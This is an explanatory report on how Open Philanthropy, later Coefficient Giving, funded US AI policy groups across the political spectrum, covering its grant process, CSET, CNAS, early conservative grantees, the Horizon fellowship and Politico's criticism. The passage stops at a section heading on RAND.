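# Open Philanthropy's funding of US AI policy groups across the political spectrum

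## Who paid for AI policy groups, and how their politics are classed

Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, is a US organization that researches charitable causes and advises rich donors on where to give. It is the largest philanthropic funder of US AI policy work aimed at catastrophic risk, the danger that advanced AI helps someone commit mass killing or escapes human control. The groups it supports write policy proposals, place technical specialists in government offices, or press lawmakers for rules on AI companies. Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, pays for most of the grants. The couple give heavily to Democrats, but Open Philanthropy calls its AI policy work nonpartisan.

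The organization began funding AI safety in 2015. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding (recruiting and training people for the field), with more than $1 billion expected in 2026. Those totals do not list policy groups in Washington separately.

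### From first conversation to payment

A grant usually starts with a staff member, the grant investigator, who spots a person or organization worth talking to. Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process* describes five stages from there:

1. The investigator writes a short note for senior colleagues, who decide whether the idea deserves more time.
2. An investigation follows, typically of one to three months. It takes about 20 hours of the applicant's time and covers the planned work, the likely obstacles, and what the group would do with grants of different sizes.
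3. The investigator sends a fuller case to a manager and senior leadership. They give or refuse conditional approval, often within a week or two.
4. The organization formally recommends the grant to a body that can pay it. That body runs its own legal checks and accepts or declines.
5. After payment the investigator checks in, commonly every six months. A renewal needs a new investigation.

Some grants take a shorter route, since some senior staff control small discretionary pools and renewals often skip the first stage. In 2026 the leadership also reduced the number of approvals, so a typical grant now needs active sign-off from one person besides the investigator. One $10 million AI safety grant went from first conversation to approval in 12 days. The fifth stage matters for any group that depends on this money, because a funder can drop a grantee just by letting its grant run out.

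Most of the staff who recommend grants work for Coefficient Giving LLC, which generally does not fund the grants itself. Coefficient Giving's *Our Structure* lists the funders, which include Good Ventures, a public charity that belongs to Coefficient Giving, donor-advised funds (charitable accounts whose holders suggest where the money goes), and an "action fund" in a tax category that allows far more lobbying than a charity may do. Tuna chairs the LLC's board and Moskovitz sits on it, so the main donors also oversee the people who advise them.

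Good Ventures has relied almost entirely on Open Philanthropy's advice. It reported that it employed no full-time staff and depended on Open Philanthropy and GiveWell, a charity evaluator. In 2023 it paid $575 million in grants that Open Philanthropy recommended, and only about $4 million in other areas it chose itself. However, Good Ventures could refuse recommendations from the beginning. An early policy on Open Philanthropy's website, from when the project was still part of GiveWell, gave Good Ventures the final decision and allowed staff who disagreed to take a grant to other donors.

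Coefficient Giving directed more than $1 billion in 2025, including more than $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). Some of these donors put money into a pooled fund that staff allocate, while others receive a custom "menu" of possible grants and decide on each one themselves (Coefficient Giving, 2025).

The statement "Open Philanthropy funds X" is therefore ambiguous. It can mean that staff judged X worth funding, that Good Ventures paid for X, or that a third party paid on the staff's advice. The lack of a grant is even harder to interpret. If a conservative think tank has no grant, outsiders can't tell whether it failed to persuade the staff or whether it persuaded them but a donor refused.

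More than 99.5% of grants with conditional approval have gone on to receive money, and in most of the exceptions the grantee itself asked to cancel or postpone. This rate doesn't show whether donors would accept whatever staff propose, because it counts only grants that reached conditional approval. Staff who know that a donor won't pay for a certain kind of group have little reason to spend three months investigating one, and a group they never investigate isn't counted as a refusal.

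The public grant databases contain the vast majority of grants, but Coefficient Giving's *Our Process for Publishing Grants* allows for rare omissions where publicity would endanger a grantee or make its work less effective, especially in "sensitive political or legal environments". A missing entry is therefore decent evidence, but not proof, that no grant exists.

### Why the funder wants a hearing in both parties

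Coefficient Giving works on AI because it sees a market failure. Frontier companies gain from moving fast while much of the risk falls on everyone else, so competition leaves them with too little reason to invest in safety. Philanthropy can pay for safety research, but binding rules have to come from government, and control of the US government keeps changing hands. Republicans took the White House and both chambers of Congress in January 2025. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers in November 2026, by some metrics their best result since Watergate. Hashim judged that strong AI legislation had become much more likely.

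Even a win of that size leaves the Democrats dependent on Republicans. Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to end debate and overcome a filibuster, and *Chuck Schumer’s Victory Preserves Democrats’ Biggest Obstacle* (Mesa, 2026) puts the new majority four votes short. Budget bills can pass with 51 votes, but strict rules limit their content, and a licensing or testing regime for AI models would be hard to include. President Trump can also veto bills until January 2029, and Congress needs a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override him.

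Backing one party and waiting for it to win is risky for a funder, because although a president can do a good deal alone by executive order, the next president can undo an order just as easily. Caleb Watney, who became Coefficient Giving's head of public policy in 2026, makes a broader argument in *A Long Sequence of Small, Correct Decisions*. He writes that major policy tends to arrive in bursts after a shock, as it did after the attacks of September 11, and that nobody knows when the next burst will come or who will hold power when it does. If an idea becomes tied to one faction, the other side will often define itself against it, and each administration then dismantles what the last one built. Watney argues that AI policy needs enough support in both parties that a new government inherits the institutions and revises them. This is the funder's own rationale, given years after staff chose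 particular grantees, so it explains the aim well but cannot show what moved them to make those choices.

### Four ways to seek standing with both parties

The most obvious approach is to fund institutes that declare no party or ideology, in the hope that both sides will read them. An experiment by Jacobsen supports this. It found that nonpartisan policy analysis influenced US voters more than analysis from liberal or conservative organizations, because people tended to ignore groups from the opposing camp.

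Congressional offices are a more important audience here than voters, though, and history suggests that conservative ones can see even a scrupulously neutral institute as part of the old liberal establishment. *Information Wars* (Fagan 2020), a dissertation on think tanks and polarization in Congress, describes how both parties once drew on the same universities, nonpartisan think tanks and government agencies. Their shared expertise supported a large expansion of federal domestic policy between the 1950s and the 1970s. Ideological conservatives then rejected that expertise and built a rival system around a few think tanks of their own.

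A funder can instead back a single organization that hires both Republicans and Democrats, so that each party's offices deal with someone who has worked on their side. Research on newsrooms gives a rough idea of how much this helps. PsyPost's *A newsroom’s political makeup affects public trust, study finds* describes a study in which Democrats and Republicans both trusted an outlet much less when the other side dominated its staff. A balanced newsroom earned no more trust than one that disclosed nothing about its staff's politics. If policy groups work the same way, and they may not, hiring from both parties protects a group from suspicion but earns it little extra goodwill.

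A small organization with a mixed staff can also lose its political balance easily, because the Republican half may be just two people who could leave. Positions that everyone on a mixed staff can sign also tend to be cautious.

One option is to fund openly conservative and openly progressive groups side by side, with each arguing in its own party's terms. Conservative groups might talk about national strength and family, and progressive groups about workers' rights and corporate power. Watney wants think tanks and journals "in every nook and cul-de-sac of the political spectrum". If Fagan is right about where conservatives in Congress get their ideas, this approach reaches people a neutral institute cannot.

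Donors who give to Democrats may find this harder than the other approaches, because a conservative group they fund for its AI work may also campaign against abortion or for lower taxes. The group takes a risk too, since rivals can trace the money. InfluenceWatch, a website that the conservative Capital Research Center runs to track advocacy funding, places Coefficient Giving within the "grantmaking network" of Moskovitz and Tuna. A conservative group listed there would have to explain the funding to its allies.

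Coefficient Giving staff can find a promising group, investigate it and refer it to another donor. A donor with Republican ties can fund a conservative group without embarrassing it, and Good Ventures does not have to put its name to work it dislikes. Coefficient Giving offers custom menus partly for fields where it thinks a wider range of funders is especially important.

By November 2025, outside donors had given more than $300 million on Open Philanthropy's advice over about two years, but The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that most of it went to global health. An AI policy group that Good Ventures turns away must therefore look to a smaller pool of money, most of which has gone to other causes, and each donor in it can refuse. Even if the money eventually arrives, that uncertainty makes it harder for the group to hire people on multi-year contracts.

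The evidence gives a funder some reason to combine these approaches. The two experiments suggest that a partisan label mostly repels the other side. Fagan's history suggests that the lack of a label can also repel conservatives in Congress. Neutral institutes and openly conservative ones reach different people, so giving more money to one kind does not make up for having none of the other.

### A rule for classing a group's politics

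How politically diverse a funder's grantees look depends on how one classifies them, and the usual labels are unreliable. "Nonpartisan" is the least reliable. US tax law bars 501(c)(3) charities from supporting or opposing candidates, so think tanks that are openly conservative or progressive also call themselves nonpartisan.

A workable rule is to class a group as conservative, libertarian or progressive if it describes itself that way. A group that declares no party or ideology counts as nonpartisan unless its leaders and its regular audience both come mainly from one side (two thirds is a reasonable threshold), in which case it counts as right-of-center or left-of-center. Staff background is recorded as a lean but does not change the class, because junior staff turn over quickly and a past employer is an imperfect guide to anyone's views. The donor's politics do not affect the class either.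 If they did, every Good Ventures grantee would count as Democratic by definition, and it would be impossible to assess how widely the grants were spread across the political spectrum.

Take an invented group, the Tidewater AI Center:

| Marker | Tidewater AI Center | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Self-description | "A bipartisan center for sound AI policy" | No declared ideology |
| Leadership | Director is a career civil servant; deputy is a former aide to a Republican senator | Mixed |
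| Staff background | 18 of 20 policy staff (90%) have worked for Democrats | Strong Democratic lean |
| Audience | Briefed 60 congressional offices last year, 33 Democratic and 27 Republican | Mixed |

Tidewater is a nonpartisan group with a Democratic-leaning staff. Mentioning only its mission or only the 90% figure would be truthful but misleading. If both leaders had come from Democratic offices and 54 of the 60 briefings had gone to Democrats, Tidewater would be a left-of-center group, even with the same mission statement and staff. Hiring one conservative fellow would not change that.

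The classification of a group's politics does not predict whether people will trust it. Based on the newsroom study, a Republican aide who learns about the 90% may stop returning Tidewater's calls, even though Tidewater has briefed 27 Republican offices and has a Republican deputy.

### Access, adoption and outcome

Groups and their critics both use the word "influence" loosely, to mean at least three things. Access means that officials hear from a group, whether by meeting with it, inviting its expert to testify, or calling with a question before a vote. Adoption means that officials include something the group proposed in a bill, an executive order or an agency's plan. An outcome is a change in what government does, such as an inspection that would not otherwise have happened or a harmful bill that fails.

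A policy proposal can be adopted without achieving most of its intended outcome, as has happened with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal office that tests AI models. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan gave the office a list of tasks, which counts as adoption for anyone who had proposed them. Watney estimates that carrying out the tasks would cost about $84 million a year, and blames inertia and low political salience for the government's failure to provide the money. Most of the intended outcome will be missing until the office has the money and staff it needs.

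The evidence is also weaker for adoption than for access, and weaker still for outcomes. Witness lists and meeting records can establish access fairly well. To assess adoption, one can compare a group's proposal with the text of a bill, though several groups often propose the same thing and officials may already have had the idea. Crediting a group with an outcome requires judging what the government would have done without it. Groups report their meetings far more readily than they attempt that judgment, but a group can hold many meetings without changing anything.

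## National security institutes and early conservative grantees, 2015–2022

Open Philanthropy first reached both parties on AI policy by funding nonpartisan national security groups. In those years it also funded conservative and libertarian groups directly, but for work on prisons and immigration.

### A think tank for security officials

Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* explains why staff recommended a grant of $55 million over five years in January 2019 to launch a new think tank, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). In *Helen Toner on the new 30-person research group in DC*, Wiblin and Harris (2019) called it Open Philanthropy's largest grant to date. CSET studies what new technologies mean for national security and began with AI. Its founding director, Jason Matheny, had run IARPA, the US intelligence community's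 research agency. He also sat on a national commission on AI that Congress created in 2018.

Matheny's standing with security officials was a large part of the case for funding. Open Philanthropy staff spoke to leaders in defense, intelligence and policymaking, and concluded that people in those fields found him credible. His founding team included William Hannas, who had analyzed Chinese science and technology for the CIA, and Michael Sulmeyer, who had worked on cyber policy and arms control at the Pentagon. Helen Toner, the director of strategy, had worked at Open Philanthropy and then spent nine months studying AI in Beijing.

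Open Philanthropy expected demands for government action on AI to grow, and wanted officials to have good advice when that happened. Staff also thought national security officials focused too much on technological superiority. A lead over China does not prevent accidents, and a race to gain one could make accidents more likely.

Open Philanthropy called CSET's work nonpartisan but did not argue on the grant page that Republicans in particular would listen to it. Still, there were reasons to expect they would. When CSET opened, a Republican was president and much of the security establishment was reorganizing around competition with China. Toner told Wiblin and Harris that CSET chose many of its topics from conversations with officials, and that much of what the officials wanted to know concerned AI and US-China competition. A Republican aide who distrusts think tanks on regulation may still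 want to know what the Chinese military is buying. Fagan's account of conservatives rejecting neutral expertise centers on the growth of domestic policy, so conservatives may have distrusted defense specialists less.

The security framing also gave safety proposals a practical purpose. CSET's early recommendations included a national test bed for AI products and technical standards for safety and reliability. Toner argued that such standards would help the government deploy AI in important settings, a goal defense officials could support even if they weren't worried about catastrophe. The first Trump administration was probably less receptive to another early set of proposals, which called for changes to visas and green cards to attract AI researchers.

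Open Philanthropy recommended another $8 million for CSET in January 2021. Good Ventures' *Center for Security and Emerging Technology — General Support (August 2021)* records a further $38.92 million over three years, bringing the total to $101.92 million. Staff had written in 2019 that they would have to reconsider their support if Matheny left. He joined the Biden White House in March 2021, five months before the August grant, so they evidently judged that CSET could succeed without him.

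### What CSET's expertise bought

CSET appears to have gained access to both parties. Its *2024 Annual Report* (2025) lists briefings for the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party and the Senate's homeland security committee, at a time when Republicans controlled the House and Democrats controlled the Senate. Its researchers also testified twice before the Senate Judiciary Committee in 2024. CSET's *Funding Policy* lists Elon Musk's foundation as a donor of at least $1 million, but Open Philanthropy is the only donor listed at $10 million or more.

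Adoption is harder to show, partly because CSET's researchers can assess policies but the center does not lobby or advocate for them. Toner gave modest examples in ChinaTalk's *Helen Toner Takes the Reins at CSET* (2025). An agency told CSET that one of the center's explainers had directly affected which AI terms the agency chose for an influential document. CSET also pressed the Biden administration on whether it had the data to enforce controls on US investment abroad.

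CSET's ties to that administration later drew a Republican attack. According to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026), Matheny brought Ben Buchanan from CSET into the White House under a law that lets agencies borrow staff from universities. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary, and the government reimbursed the university. He helped design restrictions on exports of advanced chips to China. In 2024 Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, wrote to federal agencies that AI fellows hired this way might be serving their organizations' funders, and named Moskovitz.

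Buchanan replied that he had followed every ethics rule and answered only to the president and senior White House staff, and that Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts. The Washington Examiner also acknowledged that these ties do not show that donors dictated anyone's views. But the episode exposes a weakness in the national security approach. Restricting China's access to chips is among the most hawkish AI policies, yet the people behind it still faced suspicion about who had paid for their careers. One of CSET's goals is to place staff in government, where the party out of power will see them working for the other side.

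The interest in China may not last either. In the ChinaTalk interview, Toner, by then CSET's interim executive director, said that competition with China had been the organizing principle of US national security and that AI was only one part of it. She was no longer sure this was true in Trump's second term. She said technology investors on the right wanted to sell to China, while Trump's populist base would rather slow AI down, and neither group worried as much about the rivalry. If she is right, an institute that won a Republican audience through its China expertise needs another way to appeal to that audience.

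### Grants to the Center for a New American Security

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) counts as a nonpartisan group and already had an audience in both parties when Open Philanthropy began funding it. Two Democrats who went on to serve in the Obama administration, Kurt Campbell and Michèle Flournoy, founded it in 2007 to "reclaim the pragmatic center in the national security debate", as CNAS put it. Its chief executive, Richard Fontaine, formerly advised the Republican senator John McCain on foreign policy. CNAS's *Richard Fontaine* also lists him as a member of the Long-Term Benefit Trust of the AI company Anthropic.

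The early grants were small and tied to particular people or projects. In August 2017 Open Philanthropy supported Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the navy, to write *Technology Roulette*, a report for security officials on losing control of advanced technology. According to Open Philanthropy, a 2018 renewal let him keep presenting the report's ideas to US officials and to security leaders abroad. It later recommended $116,744 for Paul Scharre's work on AI and security, and $101,187 for a working group of experts from the US, Russia, China and Europe on ways to keep military AI from causing a war by miscalculation.

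The first large grant came in July 2022, when Open Philanthropy recommended $4,816,710 over three years to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) for work on AI policy and governance. Good Ventures' *Center for a New American Security — Work on AI Governance* gives the same date but shows a higher figure, $5,149,398, after an update in April 2024. A later renewal added $8,324,325 over another three years, according to Good Ventures. Open Philanthropy had also given CNAS a $24,350 planning grant to explore possible AI governance projects.

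Flournoy's consulting firm, WestExec, also received funding. Open Philanthropy's *WestExec — Report on Assurance in Machine Learning Systems* describes a $540,000 contract from February 2020 for a report on how the Defense Department should test deep learning systems before relying on them.

### Party balance in the stated criteria

Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*, from late 2020, is the fullest public account of this early strategy. It opens with a story that would support a case for cross-partisan funding. As the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, two foundations paid for a task force on the danger of loose nuclear weapons. The president of one foundation arranged a briefing on the task force's report for Senators Sam Nunn, a Democrat, and Richard Lugar, a Republican. Nunn later recalled that he valued Lugar's influence among Republicans, and that the two built a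 consensus in the Senate within three or four weeks. The program they created dismantled more than 7,600 warheads.

Open Philanthropy used the story for another purpose, however. A footnote limits it to an example of technology governance "having a large impact", and the post does not discuss what a Republican partner added. The goals that follow concern "transformative AI", which Open Philanthropy defined as software that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. It funded four kinds of work:

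- research into how AI might develop and which policy goals would help
- research and advocacy for the few goals that staff already thought were good, such as better ways to gain confidence that an advanced system is safe
- building the field, for example through scholarships and career advice
- training and advice for governments and companies, for which it cited CSET as an example

Open Philanthropy judged grants by whether the work had a decent chance of improving the outcome of transformative AI. The criterion did not depend on a grantee's politics, and grantees did not have to care about transformative AI themselves.

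Staff were cautious about advocacy because of "sign uncertainty", their term for not knowing whether some policy goals would do good or harm. Tighter US regulation might reduce catastrophic risk, or it might shift AI development to countries with lower safety standards. In Open Philanthropy's example, a $1 million grant has a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit and otherwise does nothing, so its expected value is 0.4 × 100 = 40 units, at $25,000 each. Adding a 20% chance of 100 units of harm lowers the expected value to 40 − 20 = 20 units and doubles the cost per unit to $50,000. A funder that expects many of its grants to fail can accept a high chance of no effect, but a modest chance of harm can be enough to rule a grant out.

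Research institutes suit a funder in this position because they can produce useful analysis before anyone knows which law to support. The post lists 37 grants made since 2015 that staff hoped would affect AI governance. By their estimate, 22 of these went almost entirely to governance work, and at least 12 of the 22 paid for work at institutes or firms focused on security and foreign policy. No conservative think tank appears on the list. The closest to a libertarian grantee may be Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, whose economics department is known for free-market views, but that grant funded one professor's research, not a libertarian group.

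### Direct grants to the right in other causes

In May 2016 Open Philanthropy recommended $200,000 to the foundation of the American Conservative Union, which hosts the annual CPAC conference, for a criminal justice reform project led by Pat Nolan. The case for the grant, set out in Open Philanthropy's *American Conservative Union Foundation — Center for Criminal Justice Reform (2016)*, centered on the idea that more conservative voices might increase Republican support for reform. Nolan was a conservative Republican, an evangelical Christian and a former California legislator who had served time in prison. He had already organized a coalition of conservative leaders and lacked only staff. The budget included $150,000 for an assistant's salary and benefits and $50,000 for social media.

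Staff acknowledged that they disagreed with the American Conservative Union on other issues, but took some comfort from Nolan's assurance that his project ran separately from the rest of the organization. They also worried that he would spend too much time on reforms that were popular with the conservative base but would do little to reduce the number of people in prison.

Despite both concerns, Open Philanthropy renewed its funding for the project, later renamed the Nolan Center for Justice, with $206,000 in 2017, $212,000 in 2018 and $225,000 in 2019. It made a last grant of $150,000 in 2021, again citing the need for support among conservative policymakers and the conservative base. It also recommended $530,000 for Just Liberty, a Texas group whose audience included center-right voters, because it thought Republican lawmakers were likely to listen to those voters.

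In 2015 Open Philanthropy recommended an immigration policy grant of $360,000 over two years to the Niskanen Center, a libertarian think tank that Jerry Taylor, formerly of the Cato Institute, had founded the year before. Staff wanted more low-skilled workers to be able to move to rich countries, and had found very few organizations making that case. Niskanen shared the goal, though its reason was liberty and Open Philanthropy's was welfare. Niskanen's immigration analyst had worked for a House Republican who took part in talks on an immigration bill. Staff noted that funding a libertarian group could hurt their reputation among people of other political persuasions, but thought this unlikely.

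Open Philanthropy's *Niskanen Center — Research on Immigration Policy (2018)* records a renewal of $400,000 over two years. Staff did not expect much progress in Washington during that time and funded the work mainly to preserve Niskanen's relationships and ideas for a time when prospects were better. Open Philanthropy ended its support with a $200,000 exit grant in January 2020, which Good Ventures' *Niskanen Center — Research on Immigration Policy (2020)* describes as one additional year of support.

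| Grantee | Political class | Cause | Grants counted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSET | Nonpartisan | AI | Three, 2019–2021 | $101,920,000 |
| CNAS | Nonpartisan | AI | July 2022 grant and its renewal | $13,473,723 |
| American Conservative Union Foundation | Conservative | Criminal justice | Five, 2016–2021 | $993,000 |
| Niskanen Center | Libertarian | Immigration | Three, 2015–2020 | $960,000 |

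Open Philanthropy's criminal justice funding was also unbalanced. Fox News reported in 2026 that most of the roughly $130 million it gave to the cause had gone to progressive groups. One of them, the Alliance for Safety and Justice, received $11.75 million in three grants. Fox put the American Conservative Union's share at $612,000. The grant pages add up to $993,000, which is still under 1% of the total.

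A Coefficient Giving spokesperson told Fox News that Trump signed the First Step Act, a bipartisan prison and sentencing law, in 2018, while this funding was under way. The timing is weak evidence that the funding contributed to the law. In 2016, staff had expected that it would be hard to tell how much more Nolan achieved with an assistant than he would have without one.

### Why AI had fewer conservative partners

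Nolan had spent years building his coalition before Chloe Cockburn, an Open Philanthropy program officer, approached him in late 2015. She had known of his work before she joined the organization. AI policy had no comparable figure, and Open Philanthropy observed in 2020 that few people in AI governance, whatever their politics, shared its focus on transformative AI.

A conservative advocate also had less to do on AI than on criminal justice. Republicans had a long-standing position on crime, so a conservative who argued against it from faith and human dignity could change minds that a progressive could not. Neither party had a settled position on AI in 2019. Nolan could also ask lawmakers for shorter sentences and fewer prisoners, while Open Philanthropy's staff had no comparably definite request because they were unsure whether tighter AI regulation would help or hurt. They even listed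 premature regulation as a risk of the CSET grant, because the grant could draw attention to AI. A campaign among conservative voters would have drawn far more attention than a think tank.

These reasons explain why Open Philanthropy did not fund a conservative AI campaign, but they explain less convincingly why it funded no conservative AI research. A think tank on the right could have studied military AI or competition with China without taking a position on regulation, as CNAS did, and without sharing the funder's view of transformative AI. Immigration also had few potential partners, but there staff approached Niskanen, a libertarian group in its second year, and paid for another specialist. Niskanen had one policy analyst and one research assistant on immigration in 2015, and by January 2018 its immigration program had grown to about $1 million a year.

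## Congressional fellows and the first conservative AI grantee, 2023–early 2024

In June 2023 Open Philanthropy recommended $552,500 for the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), its first AI policy grant to a group on the political right. Open Philanthropy said the money was for policy research and advocacy "intended to improve AI safety". Its two-sentence public description doesn't mention FAI's politics, and Good Ventures lists the grant in almost the same words. Staff had been wary of advocacy in 2020, so they had probably become more confident about which policies would help.

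The grant was small by Open Philanthropy's standards. In April and May of the same year, Open Philanthropy gave $15.5 million, 28 times as much, to the RAND Corporation, a large research institute that advises the US government. It also funded FAI only briefly, ending its support with an exit grant in 2024.

### The Foundation for American Innovation

FAI started in Silicon Valley in 2014 as Lincoln Labs and at first organized events where technologists could meet people from Washington. It later became Lincoln Network, and Foundation for American Innovation (2023) announced the new name that April, two months before the grant.

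FAI's politics are best described as right-of-center, based mainly on the careers of its senior staff. According to InfluenceWatch, the executive director, Zach Graves, had worked at the Cato Institute and the R Street Institute, which both favor free markets. Dan Lips, the vice president for national security, had worked at the conservative Heritage Foundation and Goldwater Institute and had advised the Senate's homeland security committee. In *FAI's 2023 Annual Report*, however, Graves promised to work with people "of all political stripes". There is less evidence about who regularly listened to FAI.

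FAI's other donors may have reassured Republican aides. The Foundation for American Innovation's *About Us* names the conservative Lynde and Harry Bradley Foundation as a major supporter, and LittleSis, a database of connections among powerful people and organizations, also lists the conservative Sarah Scaife Foundation. FAI also worked with Congress on improving lawmakers' technical expertise and digital services, according to the Hewlett Foundation's *Foundation for American Innovation* (2021), which describes a $100,000 general support grant to the group.

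Samuel Hammond, senior economist at the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), was the group's main voice on AI. In FAI's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety*, he argued that powerful AI could be more dangerous than nuclear weapons if nobody could be sure of controlling it. He wanted a government project in which the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind would disclose their plans in confidence and develop shared safety protocols. He discussed the idea with the journalist Robert Wright on May 30, 2023, in Wright and Hammond's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023). So Open Philanthropy funded a group whose leading AI writer already shared its fear of catastrophe.

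In July, after the grant, Hammond sent the Biden administration a comment on its national AI strategy, *Developing a National AI Strategy* (2023). In December he testified before the Republican-controlled House Oversight Committee. Hammond (2023) compared AI to the automobile, which transformed American institutions instead of merely replacing carriages, and argued that adopting AI too slowly was riskier for the government than adopting it. Republicans who disliked regulation could agree with that, even if they dismissed talk of extinction. It isn't clear which of these pieces the grant paid for, and the July comment came so soon after the grant that Hammond may have begun it earlier.

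FAI's staff disagreed about effective altruism, a movement with close ties to Open Philanthropy, their new funder. Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time, and many regard advanced AI as a threat to human survival. In *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, a Politico story from late 2023, Graves said that effective altruists put too much weight on very unlikely risks and that the San Francisco Bay Area was "very susceptible to cults". Hammond defended them, saying they sincerely believed what they said about AI. He accused critics who wanted more attention to racial bias of belonging to a heavily funded "woke" movement of their own. This accusation may have helped FAI with conservatives, but a researcher at CSET or CNAS could hardly have made it without losing Democratic readers.

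### How fellows reach an office

The Horizon Fellowship placed people inside Republican offices, which FAI could advise from outside. The program began at Open Philanthropy, which in 2021 invited applications from people with an interest or expertise in the long-term effects of AI and biotechnology who might want a career in US policy. Most would have no policy experience. Applicants wrote essays and a statement of motivation, and outside advisers helped review them.

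Successful applicants for think tanks and federal agencies trained part-time for eight weeks, while those headed for Congress trained full-time for three. They then had to find their own host, within three weeks for Congress or two months elsewhere, or leave the program. Program staff helped by suggesting offices, making introductions and coaching them for interviews.

Offices had good reason to accept a fellow, because someone else paid the salary and few had staff who understood AI. Open Philanthropy noted that TechCongress, a similar program, had received seven placement offers for each of its fellows in 2020.

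Open Philanthropy (2022) put the cost of the first cohort at $2,869,940 for 15 fellows, or about $191,000 each, including program administration. Ten fellows joined think tanks and other nonprofits, and three joined federal agencies. The two in Congress worked for Senator Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat, and a Senate Commerce subcommittee.

Remco Zwetsloot, who had helped launch CSET, ran that first round and then turned the program into a separate nonprofit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service. He said in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023) that most fellows earned $105,000 a year and junior fellows $70,000. He wanted people who would later accept a government salary. He also said Horizon refused money from donors who hoped to use the fellowship to influence specific policies. Fellows still decide which hosts to pursue, and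 the hosts direct their work, according to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026).

Horizon's first funder was Open Philanthropy, whose main donors remained the group's largest identifiable source of money. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* counts $30.1 million in grants to Horizon between 2022 and 2024, based on tax filings. Good Ventures paid $11.8 million of this, or 39%. Another $14 million came through the National Philanthropic Trust and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which both manage donor-advised funds, so the original donors are hard to identify.

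The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, from November 2025, counts nine Horizon fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones over several years, including some time after Republicans took power in 2025. The Heritage Foundation had also recruited Horizon fellows. In October 2023, the four senators known to have a Horizon fellow were two Democrats, Heinrich and Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut, and two Republicans, Mike Rounds of South Dakota and Todd Young of Indiana.

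This is good evidence of access to both parties, but weak evidence of the fellows' own politics (people chose offices for many reasons) or of how much responsibility each office gave them.

Fellows often stay in Washington. Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on charity, found in its assessment *Horizon Institute for Public Service* that everyone who had completed the fellowship was still working in policy or public service. But Founders Pledge thought it was too early to judge how much the program had changed their careers, and people who apply for a policy fellowship probably already want that kind of work.

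### Politico's investigation

Brendan Bordelon's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, published by Politico on October 13, 2023, reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks through Horizon. Heinrich, Rounds and Young were the three senators helping Majority Leader Chuck Schumer prepare AI legislation. Blumenthal, whose fellow had come straight from OpenAI, was working with Republican Josh Hawley on a plan to license developers of advanced AI. At least two fellows appeared in photographs from a closed Senate forum on AI.

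Neither Open Philanthropy nor Horizon disputed the placements, many of which were on Horizon's website. Both objected to what critics made of them.

Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, worried that experts funded by Open Philanthropy would push for licensing, which OpenAI and Anthropic could handle more easily than smaller rivals. Bordelon described Open Philanthropy's ties to both companies. It had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Moskovitz had joined a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021. Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on AI governance grants at Open Philanthropy, sat on Anthropic's board.

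Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesman, replied that the OpenAI money was a grant that gave Open Philanthropy no equity, and that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic. Moskovitz promised to put any return on his Anthropic investment into philanthropy. Levine also argued that rules for the most advanced models would impose costs on the richest companies and spare smaller ones. That is true of startups with no plans to build such models, but one that hoped to catch up with OpenAI would face those costs later. Sam Altman of OpenAI had urged Congress to adopt licensing, while Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark opposed it. The financial ties were real, but Bordelon had no direct evidence that they motivated the grants.

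Other critics thought the money was distorting priorities. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who co-wrote the Biden White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, called catastrophic AI risk "speculative science fiction" and feared focusing on it would distract Congress from harms AI was already causing. In the later Politico story, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, Alexander Berger, answered that data on possible catastrophes is scarce because they haven't happened yet, and that this was no reason to dismiss them.

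The same story contains a more direct allegation that funding changed a grantee's work, though it concerns biosecurity rather than AI. Nancy Connell, a former researcher at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, said her superiors pressed staff to present issues as catastrophic in order to win more Open Philanthropy grants. The center replied that its work on large biological threats long predated its first Open Philanthropy grant, in 2016.

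Bordelon showed that the congressional fellows had the opportunity to influence bills, but not that a donor directed them. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, thought the opportunity was enough to create a conflict of interest. He said fellows should not work on issues where their funder has policy interests. Zwetsloot replied that the program did not pursue particular policy goals or send fellows to particular offices. Heinrich's office said senior aides supervised its fellow, and Young's said its fellow had little to do with AI. Blumenthal's office would not say whether its fellow was helping with the licensing plan.

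Open Philanthropy was more involved in the early program than Levine suggested. He said it "did not play an active role in screening, training, or placement of fellows", but the 2021 call went out under its name, and it paid some fellows directly and had to approve renewals. Horizon and Open Philanthropy also said they did not screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term AI risk. In an August 2022 document, however, Open Philanthropy had invited people who shared its interest in "global catastrophic risks", while saying that it valued ideological diversity and did not expect any particular worldview. Such an invitation will attract people worried about these risks even without screening. Some fellows have nevertheless published essays against heavy AI regulation, according to the Washington Examiner.

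### RAND and Biden's executive order

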